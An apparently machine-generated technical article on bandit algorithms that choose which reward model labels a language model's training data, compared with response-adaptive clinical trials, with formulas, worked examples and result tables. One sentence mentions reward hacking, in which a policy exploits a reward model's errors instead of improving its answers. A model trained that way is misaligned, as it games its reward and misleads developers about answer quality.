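# Adaptive selection of reward models under policy drift, and what response-adaptive clinical trials teach about it

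## Background: reward models, bandits and adaptive trials

In adaptive reward-model selection, an algorithm chooses which of several automatic graders will score a language model's answers in each batch of training. It records how training went after each grader was used, and uses the graders with better records more often. But the language model changes as it trains. If one grader was used mostly early in training and another mostly late, their records come from different versions of the model and can differ even when the graders are equally good.

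Medical statisticians face the same difficulty in trials that assign more patients to whichever treatment seems to be working better. If patients who enrol in the second year are healthier than those who enrolled in the first, a treatment given more often in the second year will look better than it is. These designs date back to 1933, and statisticians have argued over them for decades. How far the lessons from these trials apply to language models depends on the details of both procedures.

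### Training a policy on preference pairs

The *policy* is the language model being trained. An *evaluator* is anything that scores or ranks the policy's answers. It may be an automatic metric, a general-purpose language model acting as judge, or a *reward model*, which is trained to score answers as a stand-in for human judgement.

Most of the training discussed here uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks one answer as better. Reward models themselves learn from pairs that people have labelled. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which uses the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Under that model, the probability that a person prefers the first answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the second's. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training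 adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the human labels as well as possible.

Once a reward model exists, developers can use reinforcement learning to push the policy toward answers with high scores. They subtract a penalty for moving too far from a *reference model*, usually the policy as it stood before this stage, because the reward model is only accurate on answers somewhat like those it learned from. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the best policy under that penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an exponential function of the answer's reward, then rescales. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one compares two answers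 to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y^w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y^l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^w$ the preferred answer and $y^l$ the rejected one. The policy gives an answer probability $p$, the reference model gives it $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. (Machine-learning papers usually write $\pi$ for the policy; the letter $p$ leaves $\pi$ free for another use below.)

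The loss is low when the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, by more than it has raised that of the rejected one. While the policy equals the reference model, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, for every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

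DPO as first published used human labels, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the absence of a separate reward model among its advantages. But people can't label fresh answers at every step of a long training run, so newer pipelines use a reward model to label them. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, the scores turn the answers into preference pairs, and the policy trains on those pairs with the DPO loss. The updated policy then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats. Because the reward model determines which answers count as better, the policy learns from any flaw in its scoring.

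Most pipelines use one reward model throughout. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, argue that no single model is best at everything. They cite RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, where the overall leader beat the runner-up on mathematics and safety but lost to it on factuality. Training hard against one reward model also risks *reward hacking*, in which the policy learns to exploit that model's errors instead of giving better answers. Nguyen and colleagues add that leaderboard rankings may mislead because the human labels behind them contain mistakes and ambiguous cases.

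One remedy is to run every available reward model on every answer and average the scores. Earlier work that Wu and Lu cite found that such ensembles make hacking less likely. But $N$ reward models require $N$ model calls instead of one, and reward models are often large language models themselves. Their rankings also differ. Nguyen and colleagues compared how four reward models ranked answers to MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, one pair of models reached 0.77 and another only 0.43. Averaging the scores of an accurate reward model and an inaccurate one can be worse than using the accurate one alone. LASeR and Wu and Lu's BayesianRouter instead hold several reward models and use a bandit algorithm to choose one at a time. This requires only a single call and still allows different reward models for different work.

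### Bandits, and three rules for choosing

A gambler faces a row of slot machines that look identical but pay out at different average rates. The *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after "one-armed bandit", the old slang for a slot machine, is how to choose machines over many rounds to win as much as possible. In the basic version, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets out, there are $K$ options, or *arms*, and $T$ rounds. In each round an algorithm picks one arm and observes a reward from that arm only. Each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution that is unknown at the start. *Drift*, meaning any change over time in the conditions of the comparison, breaks the assumption that these distributions are fixed.

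The problem is hard because a round can be used either for *exploitation*, which means picking the arm with the best results so far, or for *exploration*, which means trying another arm to learn more about it. An algorithm that only exploits can get stuck on a worse arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Before any trials, the algorithm estimates each arm's success rate at 50%. If it tries the worst arm first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that arm rises above 50%, so it picks the same arm again. Over many rounds the estimate settles near the true 70%, which is still higher than the 50% estimates for the two arms it has never tried.

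Three families of rules handle the conflict in different ways. We write them in the trial notation of *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023), where $\pi_{k,i}$ is the *allocation probability*, the chance of choosing option $k$ in round $i$.

The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) adds a bonus for ignorance to each arm's average. In its standard form, UCB1, the algorithm picks the arm with the largest value of

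$$\bar{y}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_k}}$$

where $\bar{y}_k$ is the average reward from arm $k$ so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $n_k$ is the number of times the algorithm has picked it. Take a run of 1,000 rounds. An arm that averages 0.6 over 100 tries has a value of about 0.97, and an arm that averages 0.4 over 10 tries has a value of about 1.58. The rule picks the second arm, since ten tries leave plenty of room for it to be better than it looks. As the tries accumulate the bonus shrinks and the average takes over.

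*Thompson sampling* gives each arm a chance equal to the probability that it is the best one:

$$\pi_{k,i} = \Pr\left(\theta_k = \max_j \theta_j \mid \text{results before round } i\right)$$

where $\theta_k$ is the true average reward of arm $k$. The probability is Bayesian. The algorithm starts with a prior distribution over each $\theta_k$ and updates it whenever it observes a reward from that arm. It never has to work out $\pi_{k,i}$ itself. It draws one plausible value of $\theta_k$ for every arm from the updated distributions, then picks the arm with the highest draw, and the chance that any given arm wins this contest is exactly the probability above. Russo and colleagues illustrate it with two arms that have had a thousand tries each, with success rates of 60% and 40%, and a third arm that looks like a 40% arm after only a handful of tries. The allocation probabilities come out at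 about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have much the same average, yet the rule all but abandons the second and keeps testing the third, because only the third could still turn out to be the best.

*Exp3* is the most cautious of the three about the world. Its designers built it for rewards that may change arbitrarily from round to round, as if an opponent had set them. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues give,

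$$\pi_{k,i} = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\exp(S_{k,i})}{\sum_{j}\exp(S_{j,i})} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

where $S_{k,i}$ is a running score for arm $k$. After each round the algorithm takes the reward, divides it by the probability with which it had picked that arm, and adds the result to the arm's score. The division makes up for unequal attention. An arm with a 10% chance gets picked in about one round in ten, but each reward then counts tenfold, so on average its score grows as if it had been picked every time. The price is that rare picks make the score jump about. The constant $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and guarantees every arm at least a $\gamma/K$ chance in every round, however bad its score.

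Thompson sampling and Exp3 randomize their choices, while UCB always makes the same choice given the same history, ties aside, so its allocation probabilities are all 0 or 1.

A bandit algorithm that chooses among reward models is called the *selector*, and the quantity it is designed to maximize is the *selector reward*. The selector reward is different from the scores that the chosen reward model gives to answers, so a batch can have high scores and a low selector reward, or the reverse.

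### Trials that adapt

In a *randomized trial*, chance decides which patient gets which treatment. Sicker patients are then no more likely than healthier ones to get a particular treatment, and doctors can't steer them to it, so a difference in outcomes too large to be explained by chance must come from the treatments. One group, the *control arm*, receives standard care or a placebo, and the other groups are compared with it. Robertson and colleagues number the control 0 and the experimental treatments 1 to $K$. Patient $i$ is assigned to treatment $k$ with probability $\pi_{k,i}$ and, if assigned to it, has outcome $Y_{k,i}$. A conventional trial keeps $\pi_{k,i}$ constant throughout, most simply at $1/(K+1)$ for every arm.

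At the end of a trial, statisticians test the *null hypothesis* that the treatments don't differ. A *type I error* is declaring a difference where there is none, and trials meant to settle a question hold its probability to a fixed level, typically 5% or 2.5%. *Power* is the probability of detecting a difference that does exist. Both get harder to manage as the number of treatments grows. Five independent tests at the 5% level have about a 23% chance of at least one type I error, so trialists comparing several treatments often control the error rate for the whole set of tests.

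A clinical trial needs more patients to achieve higher power. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) gives the example of a blood-pressure drug trial designed to detect an improvement of 5 mmHg, when individual results vary with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. For 90% power at the 5% level, the trial needs about 190 patients in each group. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting an improvement of 10 mmHg would take about a quarter as many. Sokolova and colleagues object to the conventional design on ethical as much as statistical grounds, because even if early results show that one treatment is clearly worse, patients go on receiving it until the planned end.

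*Response-adaptive randomization* (RAR) is one answer. The allocation probabilities change during the trial in response to the outcomes so far:

$$\pi_{k,i} = \Pr\left(a_{k,i}=1 \mid \boldsymbol{a}^{(i-1)}, \boldsymbol{y}^{(i-1)}\right)$$

where $a_{k,i}$ is 1 if patient $i$ gets treatment $k$ and 0 otherwise, and the two terms after the bar stand for all the assignments and outcomes of the first $i-1$ patients. Often the aim is to give more patients the better treatment, though some designs shift the probabilities to gain power instead. Robertson and colleagues also require every $\pi_{k,i}$ to be above zero. By that definition Thompson sampling and Exp3 are forms of RAR and UCB is not, even though UCB responds to outcomes just as much.

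William R. Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 as a way to allocate patents between two treatments, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) credits the same work with introducing the bandit problem. With one treatment and a control, the rule assigns the next patient to the treatment with probability $q = \Pr(\theta_1 > \theta_0)$, the probability that the treatment is better given the results so far. Trialists often move the assignment probability closer to 1/2. A popular variant in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) uses $q^c/(q^c+(1-q)^c)$ instead of $q$. Setting $c$ to 1 gives Thompson's rule, and setting it to 0 gives equal randomization. At $c = 1/2$, a 90% probability that the treatment is better gives the next patient a 75% chance of receiving it.

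According to Robertson and colleagues, Thompson sampling has since become hugely popular in machine learning, while response-adaptive randomization (RAR) remains rare and disputed in medicine, partly because of the lopsided ECMO trial on newborns in the 1980s. Part of the difference comes from how each field defines success. Bandit theory mostly measures *regret*, the reward lost by not playing the best arm in every round. Trialists give priority to the final comparison, which tests whether the declared winner really is better.

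BayesianRouter chooses reward models by Thompson sampling, so here the fields share an algorithm as well as an analogy. The parts correspond as follows.

| Notation | Clinical trial | Reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | Treatment | Evaluator |
| $i$ | Patient | Batch of prompts |
| $Y_{k,i}$ | Outcome | Selector reward |
| Change in $Y_{k,i}$ as $i$ grows | Patient drift: later patients differ from earlier ones | Policy drift: the later policy differs from the earlier one |

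The analogy is imperfect, mainly because treating one patient rarely changes the next patient, whereas every batch changes the policy that the next evaluator will score.

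## How a bandit algorithm chooses a reward model

Wu and Lu describe LASeR (Nguyen et al., NeurIPS 2025) as the first method to route training examples among several reward models. They designed BayesianRouter (ICLR 2026) to fix what they saw as LASeR's faults. In both methods, the selector learns about a reward model only by having it label some of the training data.

### One round of LASeR

Nguyen and colleagues split the training prompts into batches of 16 and use one reward model per batch. A round goes as follows.

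1. The policy reads the 16 prompts. For each prompt, LASeR takes the policy's internal representation of the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers. It averages the 16 lists into a *context vector* $\boldsymbol{c}_i$ for batch $i$.
2. The selector computes a score for every reward model from $\boldsymbol{c}_i$ and picks the reward model with the highest score.
3. The policy writes 30 answers to each prompt, the chosen reward model scores them, and LASeR samples ten preference pairs per prompt.
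4. The policy trains on those pairs with the DPO loss. The reference model is the policy from the previous pass over the data. On reasoning tasks a second term in the loss pushes up the probability of the preferred answers directly.
5. LASeR reverses the sign of the training loss and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. The result is the selector reward, which goes into the record of the chosen reward model.

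The scoring rule in step 2 is *LinUCB*, a version of UCB in which an arm's expected reward depends on the context. It assumes that the expected selector reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context vector, with separate weights for each reward model. The score of reward model $k$ is

$$\boldsymbol{c}_i^\top\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}}_k+\alpha\sqrt{\boldsymbol{c}_i^\top A_k^{-1}\boldsymbol{c}_i}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}}_k=A_k^{-1}\boldsymbol{b}_k$$

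The first term is the selector reward that the estimated weights $\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}}_k$ predict for this batch. The second is the bonus for ignorance. The matrix $A_k$ accumulates the contexts in which the selector has already tried reward model $k$, so the bonus is small for a batch that resembles those and large for an unfamiliar one. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the bonus counts. After the policy has trained, the selector updates the record of the chosen reward model and leaves the others alone:

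$$A_k\leftarrow A_k+\boldsymbol{c}_i\boldsymbol{c}_i^\top,\qquad \boldsymbol{b}_k\leftarrow \boldsymbol{b}_k+y_i\,\boldsymbol{c}_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the selector reward for the batch. $A_k$ starts as the identity matrix and $\boldsymbol{b}_k$ at random values.

Both updates are plain sums, so a selector reward from the first batch counts as much as one from the latest batch, even though the policy that produced it has since changed. The contexts also become outdated, because the policy supplies the representation of each prompt. The same prompt can therefore give a different context vector late in training than at the start.

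The selector adds little time to training. Nguyen and colleagues measured 1.27 seconds for its matrix calculations, compared with 36.39 seconds for a training step of the policy. They also tried choosing a reward model for each prompt. Accuracy was comparable, but training was much less efficient, partly because of the overhead of loading reward models onto the processors.

### A selection worked by hand

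With a one-dimensional context, $A_k$ and $\boldsymbol{b}_k$ become single numbers and the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose that the context is 1 for a batch of mathematics prompts and −1 for a batch of creative writing, that $\alpha$ is 1, and that both values of $b$ start at 0. The selector has seen five mathematics batches, using reward model 1 on four and reward model 2 on one, and a sixth now arrives.

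| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector rewards so far | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $A$ | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| $b$ | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Prediction, $b/A$ | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Bonus, $1/\sqrt{A}$ | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Score | 0.93 | 1.01 |

Both reward models have averaged 0.6. Their predictions are lower because the starting value of $A$ pulls them toward zero, and the pull is stronger for the model with less data. Reward model 2 has the higher score because its bonus is larger, so it labels the batch. The policy trains, and the selector reward is only 0.2. The update raises $A$ to 3 and $b$ to 0.8 for reward model 2, so its score on the next mathematics batch is 0.27 + 0.58, or about 0.84. Reward model 1 still has a score of 0.93, so it is chosen for that batch.

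If a batch of creative writing arrives instead, the context is −1 and the predictions change sign. Reward model 1 scores −0.48 + 0.45 = −0.03, and reward model 2 scores −0.27 + 0.58 = 0.31. The selector picks reward model 2, although it has no results from either model on writing. When the context is a single number, good results on mathematics force a low prediction for writing. A vector of 4,096 numbers makes it much easier to predict the two separately, but LinUCB still uses results from one kind of prompt to predict results on others whose vectors overlap with it.

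### What LASeR achieved

The main experiments train Meta's language model Llama-3-8B. The four reward models are also language models, with about seven billion parameters each: Zephyr-7B-Alpha, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, Eurus-7B-KTO and OLMo-7B-Instruct. Each scores an answer by the log-probability it assigns to that answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained and tested on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU.

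| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 80.41 | 69.43 | 65.66 | 71.83 |
| Average of all four scores | 82.96 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 73.65 |
| Random choice for each batch | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
| Zephyr alone (best on the leaderboard) | 84.29 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 74.87 |
| Fixed rotation | 83.90 | 72.94 | 68.02 | 74.95 |
| Qwen alone | 84.79 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 75.13 |
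| Agreement ensemble | 84.03 | 73.85 | 68.35 | 75.41 |
| LASeR with LinUCB | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |
| LASeR with Exp3 | 85.58 | 75.04 | 68.56 | 76.39 |
| LASeR with NeuralUCB | 85.73 | 75.62 | 69.15 | 76.83 |

The agreement ensemble scores 100 candidate pairs per prompt with all four reward models and keeps the ten on which they agree most. LASeR beat it by about 0.9 points while using only one reward model per batch. LASeR also beat the top-ranked model on the leaderboard by about 1.5 points, and Qwen, the best single model on these tasks, by 1.2. Choosing a reward model at random did almost as well as using the top-ranked one, so most of the gain over supervised training came from using any of these reward models at all, and the selector added another point or two.

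Most of these results come from single runs, but Nguyen and colleagues repeated LASeR, the leaderboard's top reward model and the agreement ensemble with five random seeds each. LASeR stayed ahead on every benchmark, averaging about 76.4, compared with 74.8 for the top reward model and 75.3 for the ensemble. Its scores varied by less than 0.3 points between seeds. That variation doesn't include the error from testing on a limited set of questions, which is about 1.4 points for a single method on the 1,000 GSM8K test questions, though methods that answer the same questions share part of it. The repeated runs also didn't include choosing reward models at random, the natural baseline for judging whether the selector learned anything.

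LASeR's lead over random choice is wider on open-ended requests. Nguyen and colleagues tested these with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had GPT-4o compare answers from two trained policies. LASeR's policy won 78% of comparisons with random choice, 73% with score averaging and 56% with the leaderboard's top-ranked reward model. LASeR also beat the top-ranked model when the policy was Mistral-7B (60.74 against 59.30 on the same three reasoning benchmarks) or the larger Qwen2.5-32B (54% of comparisons won).

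Only the bandit algorithm changes in the last two rows of the table. NeuralUCB replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. It scored highest but took 10.3 hours per run on average, against 5.9 for LinUCB and 6.3 for Exp3. Exp3 ignores the context and still matched LinUCB, so the context vector added little on these benchmarks. StrategyQA and GSM8K each contain questions of one kind, which leaves little for a context to distinguish. LinUCB also has to estimate about 16,400 weights, 4,096 for each of four reward models, while ten passes over the GSM8K training problems yield only about 4,200 selector rewards. WildChat, with its mixture of requests, would be a better test of the context, but Nguyen and colleagues report the Exp3 comparison only for the reasoning tasks.

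Exp3 also lost the least accuracy when random noise corrupted the reward models' scores. At a noise level of 0.3, the fixed rotation lost 1.6 points of accuracy, LASeR with LinUCB lost 0.55 and LASeR with Exp3 lost 0.26. LinUCB did better in a second stress test, which added irrelevant automatic metrics to the pool. It lost 0.13 points, against 0.4 for Exp3 and 2.15 for the rotation. The differences between Exp3 and LinUCB are small, so a designer who wants a randomized selector, with an allocation probability above zero for every reward model, could have used Exp3 here with no visible loss of accuracy.

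### BayesianRouter

Wu and Lu object that the 16 prompts in a LASeR batch may suit different reward models, that LinUCB explores too little, and that LASeR initially treats all reward models as equally good. Their method, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each preference pair, uses Thompson sampling instead of LinUCB, and starts with an estimate of each reward model's strengths.

That estimate comes from an *offline router*, which Wu and Lu train before the policy's training begins. They ran every reward model on 50,402 preference pairs with human labels and recorded whether its choice matched the label. In the router, a language model with 135 million parameters encodes the prompt together with each answer, and another layer combines the two encodings into one vector $\boldsymbol{h}$. The router learns a vector $\boldsymbol{e}_k$ for each reward model and scores that model by the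 product $\boldsymbol{h}^\top\boldsymbol{e}_k$. The main training objective applies the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs on which two reward models disagreed, treating the one that matched the label as the winner. A second objective, with less weight, trains the router to predict each reward model's success separately, so that the remaining pairs also contribute.

On new pairs from one of the two training sources, the offline router picked a reward model with the right verdict 90.3% of the time, while the best single reward model was right 81.4% of the time. On pairs from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the router's lead almost disappeared, at 87.9% against 87.7%. Wu and Lu left out pairs that all four reward models got wrong. They argue that the router should keep learning online because what it learned about each model's specialities carried over poorly to unfamiliar material, which a policy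 in training keeps producing.

During the policy's training, the selector holds a Gaussian distribution over the weights of each reward model, with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. The offline vector $\boldsymbol{e}_k$ serves as the starting mean. For each pair the selector draws one set of weights per reward model and picks the highest prediction:

$$\tilde{\boldsymbol{w}}_k\sim\mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_k,\Sigma_k),\qquad \text{choice}=\arg\max_k\ \boldsymbol{h}^\top\tilde{\boldsymbol{w}}_k$$

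The chosen reward model labels the pair, the policy trains on the whole batch, and each pair's loss becomes a selector reward $y_j$. The selector then updates every reward model that labelled at least one pair in the batch:

$$\Sigma_k^{\text{new}}=\Big(\Sigma_k^{-1}+\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_j \boldsymbol{h}_j\boldsymbol{h}_j^\top\Big)^{-1},\qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}_k^{\text{new}}=\Sigma_k^{\text{new}}\Big(\Sigma_k^{-1}\boldsymbol{\mu}_k+\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_j y_j\boldsymbol{h}_j\Big)$$

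The sums run over the pairs that reward model $k$ labelled, and $s^2$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the selector reward.

This is the same regression as LinUCB's. If the starting mean is zero and both variances are 1, $\Sigma_k^{-1}$ equals LinUCB's $A_k$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ equals its $\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}}_k$. The algorithms differ in how they use the uncertainty. In the worked example, LinUCB was certain to pick reward model 2 for the sixth batch. Given the same record, Thompson sampling would draw a value for reward model 2 from a distribution with mean 0.30 and variance 1/2, and a value for the other reward model from one with mean 0.48 and variance 1/5. Reward model 2 would have the higher draw about 41% of the time. After its bad batch, that chance would fall to about 39%, whereas LinUCB would switch to the other reward model.

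BayesianRouter makes a fresh draw for every pair in a batch of 64, so if reward model 2 had an allocation probability of 39%, it would label about 25 pairs and reward model 1 would label the rest. The selector would then have results from both models on answers from the same version of the policy. LASeR never allows this comparison, because one reward model labels its whole batch.

Wu and Lu give the offline estimate a lot of weight by setting the prior variance to 0.02 and the noise variance to 1. In the one-dimensional case, this gives the prior as much weight as 50 observed pairs. But the Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between reward models' scores, so adding the same vector to every $\boldsymbol{e}_k$ would leave that part of the offline loss unchanged. The online regression has to predict selector rewards on an absolute scale from 0 to 1. If the offline scores are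 well above that range, each reward model's estimate drops as soon as the selector uses it, which favours the models it has not used. If they are well below, using a model raises its estimate, which strengthens the selector's early preference. Wu and Lu argue that the offline and online weights play closely aligned roles, but they don't discuss this mismatch of scale.

The experiments used a Llama 3 model that had already undergone supervised training, and four reward models from the upper part of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each batch had 16 prompts, with six sampled answers and four preference pairs per prompt. The first three columns below give the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won against the model it started from, so 50 means no improvement. The last two give accuracy.

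| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice for each pair | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| BayesianRouter, no offline prior | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| BayesianRouter, offline router only | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
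| Best single reward model | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| BayesianRouter, complete | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

The row for the best single reward model gives the highest figure that any one reward model reached in each column. That model is GRM-Llama3.2-3B everywhere except on GSM8K. LASeR falls below the best single reward model in all five columns, the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues found. The two papers use different policies, reward models and prompts, so both results could be right. Together they show that LASeR's advantage over a good fixed choice depends on the setting.

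Wu and Lu also tested the online and offline parts of BayesianRouter separately. The online version, Thompson sampling without the offline prior, beats LASeR by small margins in all five columns but loses to the best single reward model in each. The offline router, which learns nothing during the policy's training, beats the online version in every column. Only the combination beats every individual reward model. In a separate replay on human-labelled pairs, which measured how often the chosen reward model was right, LASeR and the three versions ranked in the same order. On this evidence, the human labels collected beforehand helped BayesianRouter more than online adaptation alone did, though adding the online part to the offline one still helped everywhere.

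The smaller differences may not be reliable. MT-Bench has 80 prompts, so a single comparison is worth 1.25 points. On that benchmark, LASeR trails random choice by one prompt, and BayesianRouter leads the best single reward model by two. AlpacaEval-2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than BayesianRouter's 1.4-point lead there. The main table reports no repeated runs or error bars. The complete method ranks first in all five columns, which is better evidence than any single margin.

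### Why LinUCB may settle early

Wu and Lu say they moved to Thompson sampling because LinUCB, in their own experiments, "often collapses to a single fixed arm after a few batches". They suggest this happens because the selector has too few observations of each reward model and the contexts are too similar. They don't give figures for how often it happened or how many batches it took.

When all contexts are alike, the score of an unused reward model stays fixed, because its prediction doesn't change and LinUCB doesn't raise its bonus as time passes. The selector uses that model again only if the leader's score falls below this fixed score. After the bad batch in the worked example, reward model 2 had a score of 0.84 on mathematics. If reward model 1 keeps receiving 0.6 per batch, its bonus shrinks with each batch, and after seven more batches its score drops just below 0.84, so the selector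 tries reward model 2 again. If reward model 1 instead receives 0.9 per batch from now on, its score never falls that low, and reward model 2 never labels another mathematics batch, even though it has been tried only twice. A smaller $\alpha$ makes this permanent exclusion more likely because it reduces the bonus from the start. LinUCB cannot distinguish whether the leader's rewards rose because the reward model is good or because the policy has become easier to train.

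On WildChat, Nguyen and colleagues' selector used the reward models in very different proportions for different kinds of request. For mathematics it chose Qwen about half the time and made little use of OLMo and Eurus. For creative writing it chose OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen. This fits the models' RewardBench scores, which the selector did not have access to. Qwen leads OLMo and Eurus by 15 to 20 points on reasoning and trails them by nearly 40 on chat. The paper reports no collapse onto a single reward model, and its plot of each model's selector reward over the passes through GSM8K suggests that the selector kept using several.

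A difference in how prompts are batched could explain much of the disagreement. On WildChat, Nguyen and colleagues put prompts of a single category into each batch, so mathematics and writing batches have clearly different context vectors, and LinUCB can learn which reward model works best for each. Wu and Lu don't describe sorting prompts this way. When each context vector averages 16 unrelated prompts, the vectors vary only about a quarter as much as those of single prompts. LinUCB then behaves much as if it had no context, and early results strongly affect which reward model it favours. Both reports could also be right if the selector settled early on one reward model for mathematics and another for writing, because its use of reward models would still look varied across the whole run. Distinguishing such a selector from one that is still exploring would require its choices batch by batch,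 not just percentages for the whole run.

LASeR's selector chose some reward models much more often than others when the policy stayed fixed. Nguyen and colleagues also applied it to long documents, where training required too much computation, so they used the chosen reward model only to pick the best of several answers. On summarization, the selector chose Zephyr 59 percentage points more often than the next most used model. Zephyr alone scored marginally higher on that task than the selector, at 34.26 against 34.13.

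### Earlier and later designs

The idea of letting a bandit choose the training signal predates the current generation of reward models. In *DORB*, Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020) trained small text generators to write questions or to turn data into sentences, with automatic metrics as rewards. Exp3 chose which metric to optimize for the next stretch of training. The selector reward was the model's performance on held-out validation examples, averaged over all the metrics, so choosing a metric was not rewarded merely because that metric was easy to improve. A second version had one bandit per metric and a controller that chose whichever metric was lagging for the next stretch. They also tried UCB and a contextual bandit, but preferred Exp3 for its results and stability. LASeR, which Bansal also co-wrote, keeps DORB's rescaling of the selector reward but drops the validation set.

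Robotics researchers avoid part of the difficulty by training more than one policy. In *ORSO*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write candidate reward functions for simulated robots and trained a separate policy on each, so training with one reward function doesn't change the other policies. The bandit decides which policy to train next, and the selector reward is performance on the real task, such as running speed. A candidate's results still change over time because its own policy improves, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge breaks the usual bandit assumption. A slow starter may overtake an early leader that levels off. In their comparison, D3RB, an algorithm that balances regret across the candidates, did best on average. Exp3 came close behind, and both beat the greedier algorithms, including UCB. With 48 or 96 candidates and a fixed budget, however, Exp3 explored too much.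 The drawback for large language models is that this design needs a full policy for every reward model in the pool.

In those methods the selector observes some reward after each choice. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study a case in which the reward is hidden. In their *Hidden Utility Bandit*, the algorithm can either pull an arm, which yields an item whose value it never sees, or pay a teacher to say which of two items is better. Teachers share the same values but differ in reliability and price. The algorithm has to work out when a question is worth its price and which teacher to ask. It does this by planning several steps ahead, and it beat methods that asked all their questions in a fixed opening phase. The setting is simpler than reward-model selection in that the teachers' values and the arms stay fixed throughout. Its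 hidden reward is more realistic, however, because the true quality of a language model's answers is also hidden during training, and the number that LASeR observes after each batch is a substitute for it.

Newer systems mostly choose evaluators without a bandit. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a fast reward model by default and send the answers it scores with high uncertainty to a slower, stronger judge. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, use an agent based on GPT-5 to search a library of reward tools for each query. If no tool fits, the agent downloads a suitable reward model from a public repository or writes a program that checks the answer, and adds it to the library. On RewardBench 2, the agent's choices gave the right verdict 90.44% of the time, against 87.19% for the best single reward model and 87.44% for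 combining the top models. The agent matches the query to descriptions of the tools and doesn't consider how training went after earlier choices. A lucky early batch therefore can't tip the selection toward one reward model, but the agent also can't use training results to detect that a well-described tool works badly.

Other work in 2026 selected individual criteria rather than whole reward models. A *rubric* is a list of things a good answer should do, and a language model acting as judge checks each one. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows a method from the design of school tests to choose the criteria likely to be most informative about the answers being judged. Judging only half the criteria kept scores within 0.1 points of judging them all, and it cut requests to the judge by 49% on medical and science questions. *DRACO* (2026) drops a criterion from the reward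 when nearly all of the policy's attempts pass it. Before training, failure rates for the 21 criteria in its fixed list ranged from 2.8% to 81.8%, so some could provide little training signal from the start. Similarly, *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the rubric fixed within each stage, then shifts weight toward the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often.

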